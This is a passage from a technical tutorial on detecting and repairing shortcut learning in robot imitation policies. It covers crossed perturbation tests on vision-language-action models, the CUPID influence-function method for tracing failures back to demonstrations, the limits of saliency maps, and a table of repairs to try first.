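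A small drop in success also does not prove that there is no shortcut. OpenVLA-OFT seemed fairly robust to reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction. Its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object. The model had coped with rewording because it made little use of the instructions.

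Scores on the suite have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8%, about 2 points ahead of π0.5. Yet Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 carried out a scene's original task in 61% of trials where it was instructed to do a different one. The two studies may have fine-tuned π0.5 differently, but the contrast shows why a high total score on a perturbation suite can't replace a crossed test.

Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each condition. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than predicted by compounding the proportional losses from each change alone. Xie and colleagues had found that most pairs were about as hard as the harder factor alone, so the effect of combining changes seems to depend on the policy and the changes. It therefore makes sense to vary one suspected factor at a time to identify the cause, then test a few combinations to see how far performance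 can fall.

### 4. Trace the shortcut to the demonstrations

Once a crossed test has confirmed a shortcut, the engineer goes back to the log and counts how often each value of the spurious feature occurs with each expert action. In the reaching task, the marker is on the block's side in essentially all 200 episodes. With pooled data, the engineer would also compare the collections with each other, as Xing and colleagues did. If the policy lifts an empty gripper, the engineer checks whether empty grasps are missing from the log.

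Another useful test is to retrain the policy without the suspect input and compare held-out losses. If the loss barely changes, the input was redundant. In the reaching task, the loss rises from 0.008 to 0.038, so the noisy block sensor is part of the cause.

Counting works only for features that somebody logged. *CUPID*, a method by Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), instead estimates which demonstrations made the policy fail. It uses influence functions, which approximate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. The starting point is

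$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla J^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is a demonstration, $\ell(\xi)$ is the policy's loss on it, $J$ is the policy's expected result, and the matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the learned weights. A success counts as 1 and a failure as −1. The difficulty is $\nabla J$, the effect of the weights on the result, because it depends on the physics of the task. Agia and colleagues estimate it from rollouts, which turns the formula into a sum over pairs of steps:

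$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{r(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\;\sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a policy rollout with result $r(\tau)$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The term $\psi$ estimates how much the log-probability of the action $a'$ that the policy took in state $s'$ would rise if the demonstrated step $(s,a)$ were given extra weight. A demonstration gets a negative score if it mainly encouraged the actions in failed rollouts. For example, if its influence adds up to 0.4 on a failed rollout and 0.1 on a successful one, its score is $(-0.4 + 0.1)/2 = -0.15$. The engineer removes the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrains the policy.

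The bookshelf task described earlier was one of their tests. The 120 demonstrations consisted of:

- 60 with the target book alone and a white background, where the expert pulled horizontally
- 20 with another book on top and a white background, where the expert pulled vertically
- 40 with another book on top and a dark background, where the expert also pulled vertically

The two movements were equally common overall, but three quarters of the white-background demonstrations were horizontal. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 rollouts with a white background. CUPID gave low scores to the demonstrations that combined a white background with a horizontal pull. After Agia and colleagues used these scores to remove half of the data, success rose to 84%. When they instead chose the demonstrations using their knowledge of the planted correlation, success was 96%, but the difference from 84% is too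 small to be reliable with 25 rollouts.

The comparison method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish states in successful rollouts from those in failed ones, then keeps the demonstrations that resemble the successes. The failures happened when a book lay on top, so the classifier apparently associated failure with the stacked book instead of the background. Filtering this way discards the demonstrations that show how to handle a stacked book, which strengthens the shortcut. A method that favours consistent demonstrations also brought almost no gain, because the horizontal pulls were more consistent.

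In another test, the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf, and two thirds of the demonstrations showed the box being slid there. The researchers then changed the box's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked, and every rollout failed. Demo-SCORE could not run because it needs some successful rollouts. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and retraining raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%.

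In simulation, CUPID's rankings of the demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy. CUPID doesn't determine how many demonstrations to remove, and on one simulated task removing almost any of them hurt performance.

The method can only rebalance what the recordings contain. In the original reaching data, every demonstration is equally consistent with relying on the marker, so no subset would fix the policy. If four of the 200 episodes were counterexamples, a balanced set would have only eight episodes. Recording new counterexamples would be much better.

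### Saliency maps and explanations

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, may not reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models that verifiably relied on planted signals. They tested saliency-type methods, methods based on human concepts, and rankings of influential training examples. None was effective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The saliency-type methods also sometimes indicated a spurious signal in models that didn't use it.

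*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals. Neither study involved robots. CUPID also ranks training examples, but it links them to success and failure and doesn't depend on a person recognising the pattern.

A model's attention is also an unreliable guide to whether it uses a shortcut. When Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the image, the instruction's measured share of influence rose above 90% in every model, but π0 still took the shortcut in most crossed trials. Saliency maps have been more useful in training, as in the work with human gaze. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) obtains these maps from a vision-language model instead of an eye tracker, and tests its driving policies with icons that reveal the expert's action.

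People's explanations are more useful for listing what should matter than for finding out what the policy uses. An operator can say that the marker is irrelevant, but can't tell from watching successful rollouts whether the policy relies on it. *What Matters, When?* (2026) suggests a more specific diagnosis, which involves identifying the visual cue that caused the policy's mistake, the object it misidentified, and when the mistake began to affect the robot's behaviour.

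### 5. Choose a repair and test again

The right repair depends on why the policy uses the feature and whether the task needs it.

| What the tests found | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| The task doesn't need the input, and it is separate from the others | Remove it, or swap in readings from other episodes |
| The feature is visible in a camera image | Record episodes in which it varies independently, or edit the images |
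| The feature makes up for a poor measurement | Improve the sensor, then vary the feature |
| Counterexamples exist but are outnumbered | Rebalance the data, or record more of them |
| The expert's decision never varied | Record the missing alternative |
| The task needs the input, as with velocity | Keep it and add states where it and the right action disagree, for example with DAgger |
| Nobody can collect or edit data | Change the training method, and check for lost skill |

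Several of these can apply at once, as they do to the marker.

The engineer should test the new policy on the stored layouts again, so that the comparison is paired, and on fresh ones, to avoid selecting a repair that happens to suit the stored layouts. The offline edits should also be repeated, including the meaningful ones, because a repair can suppress a shortcut by making the policy less responsive to everything. Any input that carries the same information as the old shortcut, as velocity did for Lee's quadrotor, should be treated as a possible new shortcut.

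If the operator records a new set of demonstrations with the marker placed at random in half of the episodes and leaves the sensor unchanged, the GroundFscore rises from 0.20 to 0.96. Success within 3 cm rises from 21% to 87% when the marker is placed independently of the block, but falls from 99.9% to 88% when the marker is beside it. An engineer who repeated only the original test, with the marker beside the block, would therefore conclude that the repair had made the policy worse.
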